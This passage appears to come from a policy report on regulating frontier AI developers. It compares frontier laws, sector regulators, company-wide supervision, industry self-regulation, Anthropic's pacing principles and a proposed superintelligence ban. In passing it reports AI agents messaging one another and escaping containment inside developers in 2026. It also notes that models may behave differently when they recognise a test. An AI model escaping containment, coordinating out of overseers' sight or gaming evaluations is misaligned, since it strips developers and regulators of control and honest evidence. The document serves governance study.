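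California and New York cover internal use, but mainly through summaries that large developers normally send every three months. At OpenAI, 68 days passed between the first message that agents left for one another in May and the security alert in July, so the episode could have begun and ended between two summaries. Periodic reports can show whether a developer takes internal risks seriously, but they are too slow to help stop an incident.

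OpenAI has accepted that some checks should come earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The following month, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. A legal requirement for safety documents could apply long before a model became a product. But the regulator would need enough expertise to judge the documents, and OpenAI says it is hard to make safety arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

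## Proposals to combine a frontier AI law with sector regulators

Most current proposals would give one authority power over the companies that train frontier models. The regulators that already oversee banks, hospitals and schools would remain responsible for how those organisations use AI. This division fits the evidence fairly well, since the agents escaped from inside developers in the summer of 2026, while bad financial advice usually reaches a customer through a bank. But the new authority would need enough expertise to challenge developers, and the proposals differ on how much power it should have.

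### Dividing the work

The model in the earlier example invents details when its source documents are incomplete, so it reports a false income to a bank and a false allergy to a hospital. Under a combined system, the banking and medical regulators would both report the fault to the frontier authority. Its staff could see that the two reports had the same cause, demand the developer's test results and order a correction. Meanwhile, the medical regulator could tell hospitals to check allergies by hand.

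A combined system works only if the law lets regulators share confidential information and requires someone to act on it. The EU already has part of this, because its AI Office must help national authorities that lack information about a model.

| Design | Who oversees developers | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier law with a public regulator | A new body, or an existing AI institute with legal powers | Authority over training and internal use, and technical staff |
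| Entity-based supervision | A supervisor responsible for the whole company | A test of which companies to include, and continuing access to them |
| Self-regulatory organisation | An industry body under a government agency | Compulsory membership, and an agency able to overrule the body |
| Ban on superintelligence | A government body with powers to monitor and prohibit | A workable definition, limits on less advanced models and agreement with other countries |

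The new regulator that Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants could follow the first design. A government could also combine the first two, and sector regulators could keep their current powers under all four.

Some duplication is likely. For example, a developer that sells its own investment chatbot could answer to both the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the frontier authority. It makes sense for the FCA to decide how the chatbot must treat customers and for the frontier authority to decide how the developer tests and contains the model. The developer could send one incident report to both. Some faults would still fall under both authorities, so the law should specify which one leads.

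Governments also define frontier models differently. A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is at three times the EU's threshold but less than a third of California's. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition that changes over time, based on capabilities relevant to the risks. Such a definition would reflect the risks more closely than a count of operations, but a developer can estimate its computing before training starts and may not know a model's capabilities until much later.

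### How specific to be, and who decides

Schuett and colleagues offer a method for writing the frontier part of such a system. For each safety practice, they ask how specific, at most, the requirement should be, and then who should specify it. The two questions are linked because a legislature can set a broad principle in statute and leave a regulator, a standards body or the developer to turn it into precise instructions for engineers.

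They apply the method to nine practices. The table adds an invented rule for each to show what a very specific requirement might look like.

| Practice | What it involves | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Deciding in advance which capabilities call for stronger safeguards or a halt | Stop training if the model passes a named biology test |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming | Testing a model for dangers, including by trying to make it misbehave | Complete a fixed set of tests before release |
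| Model reporting and information-sharing | Telling governments and others about models and their risks | Report each large training run within 14 days |
| Security controls | Protecting model weights and other assets from theft | Have two people approve every copy of the weights |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Giving outsiders a way to report flaws | Acknowledge each report within five working days |
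| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Helping people recognise what AI has made | Put a specified watermark in every image |
| Research on AI risks | Studying the dangers that models pose | Spend 10% of research computing on safety |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Detecting and stopping harmful uses | Keep records of blocked requests for a year |
| Data input controls and audits | Checking what goes into training data | Remove all images on a list of known abuse material |

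A regulator could defend some of these rules today. For example, requiring a company to acknowledge a report of a flaw within a week does not depend on settling the science of AI safety. The biology test is much riskier, because a badly chosen test could lead a regulator to block a harmless model or allow a dangerous one. A company could meet the spending rule by relabelling ordinary research as safety work, even though the rule looks easy to enforce.

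### Model evaluations as a worked example

A 2024 rule requiring every developer to run a fixed set of tests on the finished model shortly before release would have been clear to developers and easy for inspectors to check, but it would have done nothing about the summer's escapes. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

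Apollo, which tests models for developers, gives three reasons why these tests are not enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally. Others depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would elsewhere. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside a developer with employee-like access. The timing of the Hugging Face incident still supports the argument.

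At the end of 2026, a general principle should probably still govern the choice of tests. The law could require developers to evaluate severe risks at every stage where a model might cause them. Rules for the surrounding procedure could be more specific, requiring developers to test a model before staff use it, keep complete records and report a dangerous result within a set number of days.

The legislature should create the duty and decide who can halt a test, since those choices give the state power over a company. A regulator could set the deadlines and revise them more quickly than the legislature could. Developers could propose the tests, because they know their models best, but the regulator would need the power to reject weak tests.

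The regulator could then turn developers' good practices into rules. For example, OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access. If other developers can do the same without serious difficulty, the regulator could require it of everyone without having to invent the safeguard itself.

### Do the 2024 assumptions still hold?

Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven assumptions, most of which still look sound. Risks from frontier AI remain poorly understood and change quickly, and many safety practices are immature, as the containment failures showed. Developers are still well placed to invent safeguards, but their incentives differ from the public's, and several have weakened earlier promises to pause.

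The fifth assumption is that regulators have limited expertise and access, but these limits now vary by country. The European Commission has the right of access that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lacks, but the Commission's model evaluation unit is much smaller than AISI.

It is less clear that regulators would find it easier to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An inspector who cannot tell whether a developer's safety case is sound may approve it because it looks thorough. A crude rule, such as keeping hacking tests off the internet, could then be safer than an expert's judgement, even if it sometimes blocks a useful experiment.

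The last assumption is that developers can cope with uncertain requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic can pay lawyers to interpret a vague duty, and can change their practices if a regulator disagrees. A company training its first frontier model may find both much harder.

The advice also depends on governments urgently building up regulators' capacity. A levy on developers, like the one New York plans, would help because the new regulator would not have to compete with schools and hospitals for funding.

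### Supervising the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Ball later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but the paper presents his and Ramakrishnan's views, not the government's.

The precedent for supervising a whole company comes from finance. Bank supervisors examine a bank's managers and controls as well as its individual loans, and when the United States designates a large financial company, the Federal Reserve supervises all of it. A supervisor of frontier AI companies could similarly ask who may halt a test and whether warnings reach senior managers. Evaluating a single model would not have revealed that OpenAI's managers had misjudged a security problem in July.

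The law would still need a rule for which companies it covers. If it covered every company that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, it would include a well-funded start-up with no revenue, which is exempt from the heaviest duties in California's SB 53. It would also include a company that trained three models with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations each, all just below SB 53's computing threshold.

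But a spending test could also cover a carmaker that develops driving software but no general-purpose models. The law could avoid this by covering only companies that both spend heavily and work on general-purpose models. It still wouldn't cover a small team that downloads a powerful model and adapts it for cyberattacks, so the government would still need criminal law and good cyber defences.

AIG's history is a reason not to expect too much from this design. AIG's supervisor could examine the whole company but did not understand its most dangerous business. Supervising a whole AI developer requires people who understand how it trains models, as well as its committees and reporting lines.

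### An industry body with legal powers

Governments could use some of that expertise by letting the industry write its own rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation for American securities brokers, is one example of such a system. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites FINRA as a framework that keeps up with its industry and uses the industry's expertise.

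A proposal in Lawfare, a legal publication, would put every frontier developer under a similar body. Its rules would have the force of law, and companies could appeal its decisions to a supervising government agency and then to a federal court. The executive branch was considering such a body.

Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body, so that it served the companies more than the public. The Lawfare proposal relies on carefully designed governance and the supervising agency to prevent this. Compulsory membership would also help, because a developer could not switch to a more lenient regulator as Countrywide did.

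FINRA has thousands of member firms, but a self-regulatory body for frontier AI developers might have five. If those developers paid equal fees, each would provide 20% of the budget, and their engineers might be the only people able to explain the rules to the board. The supervising agency would therefore need its own experts, which would remove some of the savings that make self-regulation attractive.

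### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law with much stronger powers on 30 November. The earlier essay by Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had called in September for companies to slow improvements in AI so that safety work could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turns the idea into five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

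- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access like an employee's.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
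- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build its next model without using its newest one. The table shows how long the work would take if the newest model made research 1.5 or four times as fast, but the developer could use it only after the wait.

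| Waiting period | Total time with research 1.5 times as fast | Total time with research four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 days | 30 days |
| 14 days | 85 days | 41 days |
| 60 days | 100 days | 75 days |
| 90 days | 110 days | 98 days |

The wait matters most when AI is most useful for research. If the newest model quadruples the speed of research, a 90-day wait more than triples the time before the next model arrives. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait adds only about ten days.

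A legal waiting period would be hard to define. A developer could introduce ten improvements of 5% each, none of them "significant" alone, and end up with a model 63% better. Anthropic's waiting period sensibly allows safety and security research to continue, but some methods for making a model more reliable also make it more capable, so evaluators inside the company would have to judge how staff were really using the model.

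### Anthropic's interest in the plan

Amodei runs one of the companies that the law would regulate. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself. A leading company may benefit from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. Anthropic has since gone public, and Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of the second essay. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that investors saw the plan as a serious threat to profits.

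Anthropic has also made some sacrifices. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company postponed the start of training for its next models by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional staff to safety-related work. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. These steps make the proposal more credible, though Anthropic can reverse them at any time.

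Two other parts of the plan are hard to explain as self-protection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further. Under the plan, complying with the federal law would also not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, supports both but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

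### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September essay compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law specialist at the University of Wyoming, told CNBC that the comparison left out the supervisors' powers. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of the CNBC report, Hill said bank supervisors can stop a line of business, limit growth, force out managers and, in extreme cases, close the bank. The proposed evaluators could only investigate and report.

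The November plan partly addresses this objection by adding a legal power to block training and releases, but the choice of evaluators remains a problem. Hill thinks evaluators resemble an internal compliance department if a company selects them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions.

Anthropic has already begun a voluntary version. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, now has employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. It adds that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether this approach will provide meaningful oversight. A law could improve on it by having the regulator assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers.

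Evaluators can also become too close to the company. Hill concedes that bank supervisors often face this criticism after a crisis, and that they have failed to prevent major collapses. Moving evaluators regularly between companies would help, but it requires more of them. Ten evaluators at each of five developers would be 50 people, more than the Commission's evaluation unit had in August. Replacing each of them after two years would mean recruiting 25 new people a year from a small pool that developers also recruit from. A single frontier authority would at least use this expertise better than a dozen sector regulators each trying to build a team of model specialists.

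### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that big laboratories can absorb the plan's fixed costs, but that it "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use.

The plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, so a firm that adapts a small model to sort invoices should not have to pay. Sacks's objection would be powerful against a law covering every model. Under this plan, it applies better to a company just approaching the frontier, which might hold back to avoid the cost. A law could reduce this problem by phasing in duties and charging fees in proportion to revenue.

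A narrow law would leave out smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about these models, especially the ones that people can download and modify until few safeguards remain. Covering all smaller models would impose the burden Sacks describes, and a developer's inspectors could not track every downloaded copy.

### A ban on superintelligence

The strictest alternative is ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British bill that would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. ControlAI is a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* page says the bill would also restrict the precursors to superintelligence and start a process for Britain to lead negotiations on an international agreement.

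Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in September 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such private members' bills very rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government would not support the bill but was considering narrower national security measures. Sobel had also proposed an emergency "kill switch" for dangerous AI. He argued in PoliticsHome that this power was necessary but would not solve the deeper problem of systems more capable than the engineers and security officials responsible for controlling them.

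Developers cannot be sure before training whether a model will count as superintelligent, so the ban would rely mostly on its limits on precursors. To enforce them, officials would need much the same access, reporting and technical staff as under the other designs. Like any British law on AI, the ban would also have little direct force over training in California.

Amodei rejects even a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because people would lose its benefits. An effective international agreement would weaken the first argument. The second depends on whether developers can make such systems safe. A ban could delay treatments for serious diseases if they can, but otherwise evaluations and waiting periods might only postpone a disaster.

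VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed something in between, with shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that shares its developers' aims, if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This is also a reason to doubt their proposal, because regulators would have to judge safeguards for systems that nobody fully understood.

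### Resilience outside the developer

All these proposals focus on a few companies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capabilities. They therefore recommend reforming institutions.

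Even under a strong frontier law, sector regulators have an important job in making the organizations they oversee resilient. A criminal can use a downloaded model that no inspector is watching, and a foreign developer may ignore the law. In both cases, a hospital is better protected if it has tested backups and can work without its computers.

Suppose a hospital faces a 10% annual chance of an attack that would cost £10 million, so its expected annual loss is £1 million. If a frontier law halves the chance of attack, the expected loss falls to £500,000. If better preparation also halves the damage, it falls to £250,000. If the law has no effect, the preparation alone still reduces the expected loss to £500,000.

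But thousands of hospitals, banks and water companies would have to make these improvements, and some have little money or technical skill. The argument that organisations change slowly is also weakest for AI developers, whose staff can use a new model for weeks before anyone else sees it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this will lead to superintelligence. If this automation speeds up development, other organisations will have less time to prepare, and a waiting period for developers would give them back some of that time.
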